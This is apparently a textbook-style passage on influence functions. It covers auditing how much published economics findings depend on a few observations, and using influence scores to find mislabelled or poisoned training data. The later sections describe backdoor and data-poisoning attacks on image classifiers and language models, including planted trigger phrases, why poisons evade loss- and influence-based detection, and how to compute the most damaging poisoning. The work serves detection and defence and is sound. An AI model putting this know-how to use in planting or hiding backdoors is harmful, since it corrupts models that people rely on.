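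In the Mexican microcredit trial, the estimated effect on profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. The decisive household mentioned earlier had a score of 4.95, so dropping it should raise the estimate to +0.40, and refitting without it gave the same value. Scoring all the households took a fraction of a second.

If a refit overturns the conclusion, the conclusion is fragile, even if the scores are inaccurate. The change in φ from the refit in step 4 is also a lower bound on the worst-case change, because the most influential set changes φ at least as much as any other set of the permitted size.

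A reassuring score has no such backing, and the approximation can miss influential observations. The distant outlier described earlier determined the sign of a slope fitted to 1,001 observations, yet its score was close to zero. When even the sum of all the positive scores falls short of Δ, the software of Broderick and colleagues reports that no solution exists. They suggest reading this as a sign that no small share of the data can produce the change, because the approximation would have found it, but the outlier shows that this reading is too generous. They do prove that the approximation's error shrinks faster than their bound on the change itself as α falls, but they don't expect the constants in the proof to be useful in practice.

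They also found a case where the scores predicted a change in the wrong direction. In a Bayesian model of seven microcredit trials, they tried to lower the logarithm of a standard deviation that measured how much the effect varied between countries. The scores predicted that dropping 0.5% of the data would lower it from −2.3 to −4.1, but it rose to −0.15 when they refit the model.

### Re-examining published economics

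The table gives some of their results from three groups of studies. The Oregon study compared people who won a lottery for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, with people who did not. The Progresa study measured how cash transfers to poor Mexican households affected consumption by those households and their better-off neighbours. The microcredit trials measured household profit.

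| Result | Estimate (standard error) | Dropped to flip the sign | Dropped to seek a significant opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progresa, poor households, last period | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.6%) | 986 (9.4%) |
| Microcredit, Mongolia | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 (1.7%) | 38 (4.0%) |
| Progresa, other households, last period | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 (0.70%) | 92 (2.2%) |
| Medicaid, health "not poor" | 0.099 (0.018) | 155 (0.66%) | 219 (0.94%) |
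| Microcredit, Mexico | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) | 15 (0.09%) |

Refits confirmed every entry except one. In the exception, dropping 92 of the better-off Progresa households reversed the sign, but the new estimate was not significant. Removing just three of those households was enough to make the original result lose significance, even though the study had already removed the largest consumption values to guard against outliers. In the Oregon data, the result for one measure of healthy days lost significance after removing 10 of about 22,000 people.

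The usual test statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, does not predict these results. It is 5.5 for Medicaid and only 1.5 for Mongolia, but flipping the sign of the Mongolia estimate takes a larger share of the data.

### Signal, noise and sample size

Broderick and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the estimated worst-case change into two factors, noise and shape. The noise is

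σ = √(n × the sum of the squared scores),

which is also √n times the robust standard error of φ. The shape is the part of the change that remains after dividing by σ. It depends mainly on α. For α = 1%, it is 0.027 if the scores follow a normal distribution, and it can never exceed √(α(1 − α)), or about 0.1. A conclusion is fragile, according to the scores, if

Δ/σ ≤ shape.

The left-hand side is a signal-to-noise ratio. Computed roughly from the published estimates and standard errors, it is 0.074, 0.049, 0.035, 0.036 and 0.006 for the table's five rows. Ranking the rows by this ratio gives almost exactly their order of robustness.

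The coin example showed that a larger sample shrinks the standard error but not the effect of losing a fixed share of the data. Since the standard error is σ/√n, dropping the worst 1% moves an estimate by 0.027√n standard errors if the scores are normally distributed. That is 0.8 standard errors for 1,000 observations, 3.9 for 22,000 and 27 for a million. The Mongolian trial had fewer than 1,000 households, so its standard error is large more because the sample is small than because the outcome is noisy.

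A result can be fragile even when nothing is wrong with the data or the model. Broderick and colleagues simulated regressions in which the model was exactly right and the noise was normal, and some were fragile. In a regression with one feature, σ is roughly the spread of the residuals divided by the spread of the feature, so fragile results come from noisy outcomes or from a feature that barely varies. Outliers matter mostly because they raise σ. For a given σ, heavy tails make the shape smaller.

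### How outliers hide one another

Adding up scores fails when the effect of deleting one point depends on whether another is still there. For example, the regression through the origin from the earlier sections has four points at (1, 1). With two points at (4, 0) instead of one, the fitted slope is 4/36 = 0.11. Dropping both outliers leaves only the four points on the line y = x, so the slope rises to 1.

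| Method | Change in slope from dropping both outliers |
|---|---|
| Sum of influence estimates | 0.10 |
| Sum of exact single deletions | 0.18 |
| Refit | 0.89 |

Deleting one outlier raises the slope only to 0.20, because the other still holds the line down. Statisticians call this masking. The leverage correction, which makes each single deletion exact, cannot remove it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the size of the effect for c identical points with leverage h in a linear regression. Deleting all of them has

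c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of deleting one. Here h is 16/36 and c is 2, so the ratio is 10.

In this example both methods still choose the right points, and the refit in the audit's last step would reveal the full change. Masking does more harm when it affects the ranking. Suppose we add two points at (1, −1.5), which lowers the slope to 0.026, and look for the two deletions that raise it most:

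| Search method | Points deleted | New slope |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, or exact single deletions | both at (1, −1.5) | 0.11 |
| Re-scoring after the first deletion | one at (1, −1.5), one at (4, 0) | 0.12 |
| Trying every pair | both at (4, 0) | 0.17 |

A single point at (1, −1.5) has more effect than a single point at (4, 0), so it scores higher. The refit then gives a lower bound that is correct but too low.

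Hu and colleagues call this problem amplification, and they describe an opposite one, cancellation. For example, a line with an intercept fitted to the four points (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −6) and (−1, −1) has a slope of −0.27. Deleting (0, −6) raises the slope by 0.52, and deleting (−1, −1) raises it by 0.27, but deleting both raises it by only 0.27. With (0, −6) in the data, the line runs below (−1, −1), so that point pulls the line's left end up. After (0, −6) is deleted, the line runs above (−1, −1), so that point pulls the left end down and deleting it lowers the slope.

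Outliers in larger datasets can go undetected in the same way. Huang and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations with a downward trend and added a cluster of ten far to the right. The fitted slope is 0.52 with the cluster and −0.99 without it. When used to find the ten points whose removal would lower the slope most, both additive methods selected a mixture of cluster points and ordinary ones, and the slope stayed positive after the refit. They also prove that for two neighbouring outliers in a regression through the origin, the sum of the exact effects of deleting each one alone tends to zero as the pair moves away, whatever the effect of deleting both.

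### Re-scoring after each deletion

The simplest remedy is a greedy search, which removes the point with the highest score, refits the model, recomputes every score and repeats. In the example with two outliers, the first deletion raises the slope by 0.09 and the second by 0.80, because the new scores account for the first outlier's absence. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed this version of the audit for linear regression in 2021.

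Huang and colleagues compared it with other methods on six datasets, three simulated and three real. In each dataset, removing some set of at most 1% of the observations flips the sign of a coefficient. A method passed if the sign changed when the model was refitted without the observations that method selected. They also timed the methods on 75,000 simulated observations with 50 features. The last two rows are optimisation methods for linear regression, which the next part explains.

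| Method | Tests passed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, added up | 1 of 6 | 0.03 seconds |
| Exact single deletions, added up | 2 of 6 | 0.05 seconds |
| Influence, re-scored after each deletion | 5 of 6 | 63 seconds |
| Exact single deletions, re-scored | 6 of 6 | 76 seconds |
| Linear programs over a grid (NetApprox) | 5 of 6 | 60 minutes |
| Integer program with a good starting point | 4 of 6 | over an hour with 10 features |

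Huang and colleagues looked for datasets that would expose failures, so the pass rates don't measure how often the methods fail in ordinary work. But the real datasets were not unusual. One recorded the activity of two genes in 65,539 cells, and 99.5% of the values for one gene were zero. Dropping 172 cells, or 0.26%, changed the slope from 0.54 to slightly below zero. Both additive methods missed this sign change even when allowed to drop 656 cells.

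The greedy search's advantage over the additive search extends beyond least squares. Hu and colleagues compared the two on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and the greedy search found sets with a larger average effect at every size tested. For the network, they used approximations instead of refitting after every deletion, which would have taken a great deal of computation because each prediction was an average over five training runs.

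Greedy search is still not guaranteed to find the best set in general. Hu and colleagues prove that it finds the best pair in cases of cancellation if that pair includes the most influential single point. If the pair doesn't include that point, the first deletion is a mistake that the search cannot undo. This happened in the table with the points at (1, −1.5). A third deletion there removes the second outlier and brings the slope to 0.5, the best possible for three deletions. Huang and colleagues argue that such near misses matter little in practice, since an analyst who would worry about two decisive observations in 10,000 would also worry about three.

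Some failures are much larger. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) used data on house values in 506 districts of Boston. They asked how many districts must be removed before the estimated effect of the share of land zoned for large plots, controlling for crime, is zero. The greedy search removed 90% of the districts, but removing the 27% that have any such land is enough. The feature is then zero in every remaining district, so its coefficient can take any value, including zero. Their definition counts this as overturning the result.

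### Certifying how many points must go

All the methods so far can show that a result is fragile, but not that it is robust. To show robustness, an algorithm has to prove that no small set of observations changes the conclusion.

With a single parameter and a strictly convex loss, the smallest such set is easy to find. The refitted parameter is at least t exactly when the remaining gradients, evaluated at t, sum to zero or less. So we can evaluate the gradients at t instead of at the original estimate, sort them, and delete the largest until the sum is no longer positive. In the example with eight points, take t = 0.15. The gradients there are 2.4 for each outlier, 1.65 for each point at (1, −1.5) and −0.85 for each point at (1, 1), for a total of 4.7. Deleting the two outliers lowers the total to −0.1, and no single point or other pair is enough. Sorting therefore finds the pair that both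 earlier searches missed, and proves that two is the minimum.

With more parameters, the gradients at the target also depend on the other coefficients, which move when points are deleted. For any fixed values of those coefficients, finding the smallest deletion is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly, provided we allow fractions of observations to be deleted. The difficulty is the search over the other coefficients. Moitra and Rohatgi handle it in several ways:

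- An exact algorithm takes time of order n to a power that grows like d³, where d is the number of features. They prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact algorithm can avoid an exponent that grows in proportion to d.
- A second algorithm divides the possible coefficients into regions and solves an approximate linear program in each. Its running time grows roughly like nᵈ, and its answer is within a chosen share of n if few points can lie very close to any one fitted surface.
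- NetApprox solves a linear program at each point of a grid. Its answer is never below the true minimum, and under a stronger condition of the same kind it is also not far above it. The grid grows exponentially with d.

In practice they used modified versions, which give valid upper and lower bounds on any dataset but no longer guarantee that the bounds are close. They applied these to all 156 ordered pairs of features in the Boston data. For 116 pairs, the upper bound was at most twice the lower bound. Some results could be overturned by removing fewer than ten districts, while others would hold whichever half of the data was removed. But the methods could handle only two or three features at a time.

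According to Huang and colleagues, Freund and Hopkins (2023) gave a similar optimisation problem to Gurobi, a commercial solver that repeatedly divides the search space and discards regions that can't contain the best answer. The version that deletes only whole observations worked badly unless it started from the fractional solution. Even then, it took more than an hour with ten features. Freund and Hopkins also developed a faster algorithm for lower bounds, but it requires strong assumptions about the data and large samples to give useful bounds.

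*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) gave the first useful certificates for realistic regressions with many features. Its algorithm ACRE separates the first-order effect of a deletion from the higher-order effects and bounds how large each can be over all sets of a given size. The bounds hold for any dataset and are nearly tight if the data come from a well-behaved distribution. They are loose if the features include indicators for categories such as countries, because deleting a few points can empty a category and make the Hessian singular. A second algorithm, OHARE, handles one set of such indicators separately.

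| Regression | Observations | Smallest set found | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do dictatorships overstate growth? | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Progresa, better-off households, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Progresa, poor households, last period | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Medicaid, health "good" or better | 23,361 | 257 | 77 |

The audit is complete for the second row, where the smallest set of households that can flip the sign has five members. In the other rows, the minimum lies between the values in the last two columns. The first regression has 209 features and took 25 seconds. Running time grows roughly with the square of the number of observations, and the Medicaid regression took nine minutes and used 34 gigabytes of memory. On a single processor core, the practical limit is about 30,000 observations and 1,000 features.

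These certificates apply to one coefficient of a linear regression, or to methods such as instrumental variables that reduce to a few linear regressions. None of these methods provides a comparable certificate for logistic regression or other likelihood models, except in the one-parameter case above. The certificates also cover only deletions, so they don't protect against someone who can insert new points.

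### Gene expression and Bayesian sampling

The scores require only a differentiable estimate, so the audit also works in very different fields. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, applied it to studies that compare the activity of thousands of genes between healthy and diseased cells. These studies fit a separate regression for each gene, usually by maximum likelihood with a distribution suited to counts. Some model settings are computed from the whole dataset, so the derivative must include how those settings change when cells are dropped.

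Biologists then summarise the results by listing the groups of related genes that appear most often among the affected ones. This step uses rankings and cut-offs, which have no derivative, so Shiffman and colleagues built a separate approximation from the scores of the individual genes. They tested both methods on more than 1,000 intestinal cells from healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis, and the calculation took minutes. Dropping less than 1% of the cells could reverse the finding for thousands of genes, and dropping a single cell was enough for hundreds of genes. At least half of the top ten gene groups could be replaced by dropping less than 1% or 2% of the cells, depending on whether the list covered genes with raised or lowered activity.

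Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, extended the audit to Bayesian analyses that use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many random parameter values in proportion to how plausible they are given the data and a prior distribution. The result is an average over the draws, so there is no zero-gradient condition to differentiate, but the average still changes smoothly with an observation's weight. As in the sampling methods for neural networks, the derivative comes from a covariance across the draws, in this case between the quantity of interest and the observation's log-likelihood.

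The analyst can reuse the original draws, so scoring requires no new sampling. But the scores are noisy because the number of draws is finite, and ranking points by score tends to select those whose scores the noise has inflated. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a form of the bootstrap to put an interval around the estimated worst-case change. The method was accurate for simple models such as linear regression but gave mixed results for hierarchical models, which estimate many related effects at once.

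### Does fragility discredit a result?

A fragile result can still be true and well supported by the usual standards. If the observations are a random sample from the population, the standard error describes how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, and chance would almost never remove exactly the observations that most support the result. Losing a random 1% of the data moves an estimate by about a tenth of a standard error, whatever the sample size, but losing the 1% that most support the result moves it by 3.9 standard errors in a sample of 22,000. In a sample of a million, even an effect 20 standard errors from zero would fail the audit.

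Broderick and colleagues accept this. They do not call fragile analyses invalid, and they advise against discarding the full-sample results. But they argue that social scientists seldom have a random sample from the population they care about. Some people refuse to answer a survey or can't be found, and they may differ from those who respond. Policymakers also apply the findings in other places and later years. If a slightly different sample could have reversed the conclusion, there is less reason to expect it to hold elsewhere. They add that an average may not be what matters. If a programme made one household rich and left the others destitute, average profit could rise, but few people would call the programme a success.

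The reply is persuasive to the extent that the target population could resemble the sample with those observations deleted. If 1% of a survey's records are lost in a computer fault, the worst case is irrelevant. If a programme's whole benefit went to 1% of households, all of which owned shops, then a region without shopkeepers is a realistic version of the deletion. These cases can't be told apart from the share alone, so the list of chosen observations is often the audit's most useful output. They may be recording errors, members of an identifiable group, or ordinary cases with large values. Influential observations aren't necessarily outliers, and as Moitra and Rohatgi point out, removing an outlier that works against a conclusion makes the conclusion stronger.

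In a large enough sample, dropping a small share of the data can always make a non-significant estimate significant, so we learn little about a particular study by finding that this is possible. When a refit gives a significant result of the opposite sign, its standard error doesn't account for the search that selected the deleted points. Dropping the 15 households in Mexico shows that the original data don't establish the direction of the effect for slightly different populations, but it isn't evidence that microcredit raises profits.

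## Finding poisoned or mislabelled training data

The previous section used influence scores to find observations that a conclusion depends on, whether or not they are wrong. The same scores can help find faulty training data, such as mislabelled examples or poisons planted by an attacker. A high score shows only that the model depends on an example, so someone still has to find out why.

### The search step by step

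1. Choose the symptom to explain. It can be one bad prediction or a high loss on a validation set, meaning examples kept out of training. If nobody has noticed a symptom, use each training point's own loss.
2. Score every training point with the deletion formula.
3. Inspect the top-ranked points, and correct or remove the faulty ones.
4. Refit the model on the cleaned data.
5. Check that the symptom has gone and that the model still does well on other inputs. As before, removing a random set of the same size serves as a control.

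The choice of symptom determines the score:

| Symptom | Quantity of interest φ | Score | Most suspicious points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad prediction | Loss on that input with its correct label | ∇φᵀH⁻¹gₖ | Most negative |
| High validation loss | Sum of the losses on trusted examples | ∇φᵀH⁻¹gₖ | Most negative |
| None | The training point's own loss | gₖᵀH⁻¹gₖ | Largest |

A negative score means that deleting the point should lower the loss. In the hospital model, which misclassified many children, Koh and Liang found large negative scores for the three training children who had returned to hospital and a large positive score for the one who had not. All four records were correct, but the training data lacked other children, so adding those children would have been better than deleting the three records.

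### Ranking without a symptom

Self-influence estimates how much a training example's loss would rise if the example were left out of training. The rise is small if many similar examples carry the same label, because the model can learn to predict that label from them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that when an example is one of a kind, only training on the example itself keeps its loss down. Mislabelled examples often have high self-influence for this reason, since similar examples carry a different label.

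In logistic regression, self-influence is

σ(−yθ̂ᵀx)² · xᵀH⁻¹x.

The first factor is the squared probability that the model gives the opposite label. Ranking by loss uses only this probability. The second factor is larger for points with unusual features, where a wrong label can change the fitted model more. Suppose the model gives a probability of 10% to the recorded label of each of two emails. If xᵀH⁻¹x is 0.01 for the first email and 0.2 for the second, their losses are equal but their self-influences are about 0.008 and 0.16.

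Koh and Liang compared the two rankings on 4,147 training emails, using a logistic regression that classified them as spam or not from the words they contained. They flipped a random 10% of the labels, then simulated an inspector who checked emails in ranked order and corrected any flipped labels he found. They repeated this 40 times with different flips. For the same number of checks, ranking by self-influence uncovered more flipped labels than ranking by loss or checking at random, and it required no test data.

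Results for neural networks vary more. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the examples in a small handwritten-digit dataset. They computed each example's self-influence with the proximal Bregman response function, and the 20% with the highest values included over 80% of the mislabelled examples. *f-INE* (2025) compares influence methods with 20% of the digits mislabelled. It reports that influence functions did about 4% worse than its own method, which allows for the randomness of training, and that TRAK, a faster influence method that randomly compresses the gradients, did about 14% worse.

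On a subset of the CIFAR-10 photographs, however, finding 80% of the mislabelled images with influence functions required checking 75% of the training images, hardly better than chance. A method that compares losses between two models required only 300 checks. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024), which reports this test, argues that influence functions failed because gradient-based self-influence essentially measures the size of each point's gradient. This can mislead when a network has memorised a wrong label, because the gradient at that point is then close to zero.

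### Why planted examples can score low

Poisoned examples usually share a pattern, whereas random labelling errors have little in common. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker uses poisoned examples to train the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image.

Suppose that without the trigger, a logistic model gives the wrong label log-odds of −2, or a probability of 12%. The trigger adds a weight w to the log-odds, and the model has an L2 penalty of w²/2. The attacker plants k identical examples with the trigger and the wrong label, and no clean example contains the trigger. The fitted weight then satisfies w = kσ(2 − w), which gives:

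| Poisons | Probability of the wrong label with the trigger | Loss of each poison | Self-influence of each poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1.48 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 71% | 0.34 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.0004 |

A single poisoned example is easy to spot, but it rarely makes the model predict the wrong label. With 100 poisoned examples, the attack works, and each one appears to have little effect because the other 99 would keep the backdoor in place without it. This is the masking problem from the previous section, and it prevents ranking by either loss or self-influence from finding the poisoned examples.

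Knowing a bad output avoids the problem in this example. If the quantity of interest is the trigger's weight, deleting any one of the 100 poisons lowers it by an estimated 0.009, and deleting a clean example leaves it unchanged. All 100 poisons therefore rank above every clean example, even though their scores are tiny. However, the scores greatly underestimate the poisons' combined effect. They add up to 0.87, but deleting all the poisons lowers the weight from 4.95 to zero.

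In a real network, clean examples also have some influence on the bad output, and poisons can rank low because their gradients are small. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) divides each gradient by its length, so that the ranking depends on direction and a low loss no longer lowers a point's rank. In the example, this raises the size of each poison's gradient from 0.05 to 1. But it also enlarges the small gradients of clean examples that the model fits well, and in the language-model tests described earlier, such scaling seemed to favour very short texts.

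Clean data can also strengthen poisons. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor on their own. The same poisons created a reliable backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. In a simplified model, the clean examples made clear that the bad behaviour goes with the trigger and not with the task as a whole. The effect appeared in language models and an image classifier. A dataset that passed a check on its own therefore needs another check after it is merged with other data.

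### From one bad output back to its source

A bad prediction is easiest to trace when the input itself is in the training data with the wrong label. Rubinstein and Hopkins created such cases using a logistic regression trained to distinguish cars from trucks on 9,600 images with 2,048 features each. They added a mislabelled test image to the training data, such as a car labelled "truck", and estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for that image. Ordinary influence tended to underestimate the change, while rescaled influence came much closer to the change found by refitting the model.

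The reason is leverage, which would average 0.21 here without a penalty and be higher for unusual images. An auditor who investigates only images whose ordinary influence exceeds some threshold could therefore miss this one. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect rescaling to be a secure general defence.

Attacks on deep networks are harder to trace. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, began from the finding that even good influence estimates often fail to lead from a poisoned output to its source. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images, and poisoned between 125 and 500 of them. They used three attacks:

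- a patch in the corner of an image, with a changed label
- a faint pattern spread over the whole image, also with a changed label
- Witches' Brew, which makes imperceptible changes to images and leaves their labels correct

Each influence method started from a single image that the model misclassified because of the attack. Each cell in the table gives the precision (the share of flagged images that were poisons), then the recall (the share of poisons that the method flagged).

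| Dataset and attack | TRAK | EK-FAC | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 1.9% / 94% | 2.8% / 67% | 17.6% / 99% |
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 1.4% / 71% | 2.9% / 100% | 13.3% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 1.0% / 50% | 0.8% / 17% | 3.3% / 19% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 1.4% / 100% | 3.2% / 70% | 37.3% / 97% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 0.5% / 97% | 0.9% / 97% | 2.9% / 100% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.2% / 48% | 0.4% / 47% | 2.1% / 62% |

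For the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC found all 500 poisoned images, but its precision implies that it flagged about 17,000 in total, a third of the training data. Δ-Influence flagged about 3,800.

Δ-Influence measures changes in EK-FAC scores. It estimates how much each training image supports the model's wrong answer for the affected image. It then gives the affected image a random label, and blurs, rotates or recolours it, before computing the scores again. It repeats this with several such changes and flags a training image if its score falls by more than a set threshold in nearly all of them.

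If a classifier gives label j the score uⱼ, its loss on label y is log(Σ exp(uⱼ)) − u_y. Changing the label from the wrong answer to another label therefore adds u_wrong − u_other to the loss, which is the margin by which the wrong answer outscores the other label. If only the label changes, the change in a training image's influence is the estimated effect of deleting that image on this margin. Deleting a poisoned image should shrink the margin whichever other label one picks, while a clean image may support the wrong answer against only some labels.

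Li and colleagues also tested label changes and image changes separately. For the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, changing only the label found every poison, but with a precision of 6%. Changing only the image raised the precision to 29% but found 26% of the poisons.

Retraining without the images flagged by Δ-Influence kept the attack's success rate below 5% in all six settings, while retraining without those flagged by EK-FAC did so in only three. The researchers tuned the thresholds on validation data to balance detection against false alarms, which is harder for a defender with no known poisons to tune on.

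The Witches' Brew results show that recall can be a poor measure of success. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19% of the poisons, yet retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack. Removing the other 81% instead left the attack fully effective. A few poisons seem to have caused most of the effect, although removing the roughly 2,800 clean images that were also flagged may have helped stop the attack.

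Results also depend on which examples the search starts from. When Li and colleagues started from a known training poison instead of a misclassified test image, retraining stopped Witches' Brew on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. Starting from several bad outputs is a better use of extra information. On larger photographs with a patch attack, using five affected images instead of one raised the precision of Δ-Influence from 49% to 67%. With one affected image, retraining after EK-FAC also stopped this attack, but EK-FAC removed so many clean images that the model's test accuracy was 69%, compared with 80% for Δ-Influence.

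### Poisons in language-model training data

Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function*, applied a similar idea to text. In the first experiment, Li fine-tuned a small language model on 50,000 examples from ten tasks, after replacing people's names with "James Bond" and changing the sentiment label to positive in 1,000 of them. The poisoned model classified more texts as positive. For film reviews, the share rose from 42% to 52%.

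Li computed each training example's average EK-FAC influence on 100 test inputs, then recomputed it after inverting the inputs' sentiment. For an ordinary example, the influence should change sign. The method flags examples whose influence is strong and keeps its sign. It needs no list of triggers, but Li chose the test inputs with the highest concentration of the trigger phrase, reasoning that users would notice harm there first.

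The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisons. A random selection of the same size would contain about 13. After retraining without the flagged examples, the share of positive answers returned to about the level of a model trained on clean data, even though 977 poisons remained. Either a few poisons mattered far more than the rest, or removing the 630 clean examples caused much of the change. Retraining without 653 random examples would help distinguish these explanations.

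Li got clearer results in a second experiment, which poisoned 1% of a set of school mathematics problems so that the model would answer "James Bond always wins" when the trigger appeared. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100, compared with one expected by chance. After retraining without those 100 examples, the model no longer produced the planted answer, and its accuracy was unchanged.

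Ranking by loss did much worse. In Li's comparison, none of the 1,000 highest-loss examples was poisoned. The backdoor calculation predicts this for a pattern that the model has learned well, which shows why success with random label flips doesn't carry over to deliberate attacks.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, added a second filter. They studied models that summarise documents, where poisoned training summaries reversed the sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced a social bias. There was no trigger, so the damage appeared on ordinary inputs. Their defence has two stages:

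1. Compute each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean validation documents with a fast approximation, and keep the 20% with the largest absolute values.
2. Check these candidates with separate tools for sentiment, toxicity, factual consistency and bias, and flag any that fail.

With 10% of the training data poisoned, the top 20% contained 86% of the sentiment poisons for BART, one of nine models tested. About 43% of these candidates were therefore poisons, and the second-stage filter raised the precision to 95%. The reported recall of 93% must refer to poisons among the candidates, since the filter can't recover those the first stage missed, so the overall recall is about 80%.

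The filter works because the defender knows what kind of damage to look for, so a new kind of attack would need a new check. The first stage can also miss poisons. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread them evenly across high, medium and low influence levels, the reported recall fell from 90% to 74%.

To remove the effect of the flagged examples without refitting, Thota and Nilizadeh adjusted the trained model to increase its loss on them. By their measure, this undid 85% of the poisoning in 14 minutes, while refitting undid all of it in 18. The adjustment saves more time on larger models. But when Li and colleagues tried methods of this type on images, the models lost accuracy because many of the flagged images were clean. Refitting was much less sensitive to such mistakes.

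### Trusting the reference data

A validation set can hide an attack in two ways. If it contains no triggers, a backdoor doesn't affect the validation loss, so every poison in the earlier example would score zero. If it comes from the same source as the training data, it may contain poisons itself. Training poisons then help the model predict the poisoned validation examples, so deleting them appears to raise the validation loss, and they rank among the most useful data.

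Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that defenders without clean data can build a validation set from training examples with low influence. This assumes that poisons have high influence, but an attacker may try to keep their influence low. It also requires a reference set to compute the first scores. A small set of hand-checked examples is safer. To find a backdoor, the set should include inputs on which the model is known to fail.

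### Rare examples and the base-rate problem

Harmless examples can have high scores because they are unusual. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) ranked ImageNet photographs by self-influence. Images from the top tenth were either mislabelled or ambiguous, with cluttered backgrounds and several objects besides the labelled one. In the bottom tenth, the labelled object usually filled most of the picture. The score measures how hard an example's label is to predict from the other examples, and a correct label on a rare case can be as hard to predict as a wrong one. Deleting every high-scoring example would remove much of what the model learns about rare cases.

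Most data are clean, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a filter for collections of images with text, provides realistic error rates. It uses influence only to decide what to look for and doesn't compute influence scores. Influence estimates add up, so a small set of poisoned examples can succeed only if their combined influence is large. The filter looks for traces that such a group may leave in the data, such as repeated phrases and texts that don't fit similar images.

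Across 19 attack settings, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples on average. If those rates applied to 100,000 examples, the flagged set would look like this:

| Share poisoned | Poisons flagged | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,840 | 4,860 | 67% |
| 1% | 984 | 5,346 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 5,395 | 1.8% |

At a poison rate of 0.1%, an inspector would see 55 clean examples for every poison. Checking all 5,493 flagged examples at 30 seconds each would take 46 hours. For half of the flagged examples to be poisons, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.4% to about 0.1%. The recall in the last row is also optimistic, because when one attack was tested at different poison rates, TraceGuard missed the poisons at every rate below 5%.

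The two-stage summarisation defence has the same problem. Its figures for BART imply that the second filter wrongly flags about 4% of the clean candidates. With the same error rates and a poison rate of 0.1%, only one flagged example in ten would be a poison. Most experiments in this section altered between 1% and 20% of the data, so the methods would probably have lower precision on a dataset with fewer errors. Even a perfect ranking has low precision if the list is too long. If 0.1% of the data are poisoned, at least 90% of the examples in the top 1% are clean.

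How much this matters depends on what happens to the flagged examples. A developer with plenty of data may be willing to lose 5% of the clean examples to remove nearly all the poisons, if the refitted model still works well on rare cases. But when only 1.8% of the flagged examples are poisoned, the developer can't justify accusing the people who supplied the data. A list of flagged examples also doesn't show that an attack took place, since TraceGuard removed between 5% and 20% of collections that contained no poisons.

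### Scores as evidence

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that whoever trains a model can change its influence scores while keeping its test accuracy similar. A score is therefore weak evidence if it comes from someone with a stake in the result, for example in a dispute over who supplied harmful data or how much to pay for useful data. An independent party should be able to repeat the training and recompute the scores, and should confirm the result with refits before anyone assigns blame.

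## Working out the most damaging data change

Detection starts after bad data have arrived, but someone who trains on outside data, such as user reports or web pages, may also want to know in advance how much harm a given amount of bad data could do. To find out, we search for the worst change an attacker could make, using the influence estimate to choose the direction of the search.

### A model fit inside a search

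Suppose an attacker can add a few observations to the clean data and wants to raise a quantity of interest φ, such as the loss on the clean data. Write z for the added observations. The attacker's problem is to

- choose z from the allowed values to maximise φ(θ̂(z)),
- where θ̂(z) minimises the loss on the clean data and z together.

This is a bilevel problem because the outer objective depends on the solution of the inner optimisation. Evaluating each candidate z therefore requires refitting the model.

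If the loss is strictly convex, we can replace the inner fit by the equation ∇L(θ̂, z) = 0 without changing the problem.

Differentiating this equation with respect to the features x of one added observation, then applying the chain rule, gives the poisoning gradient:

dφ/dx = −∇φᵀH⁻¹ ∂²ℓ(z, θ̂)/∂θ∂x.

This is the mixed-derivative formula for edits, used here for gradient ascent, and H includes the curvature of the added observations. Koh and Liang note that earlier work on poisoning derived equivalent gradients from the optimality conditions, without mentioning influence. As before, one solve with H is enough for all the added observations.

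A search moves the added observations a small step in the direction that increases the damage, refits the model and computes a new gradient. The refits keep first-order errors from building up, so the damage measured at the end is exact for the data the search has found. A single long extrapolation leaves these errors uncorrected. For example, the influence estimate overstated the effect of adding the point (4, 0) to the four points at (1, 1) by a factor of five.

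### Leverage as a measure of exposure

In the five-point regression, each point's gradient is θx² − xy and H is 20, so

dθ̂/dy = x/20.

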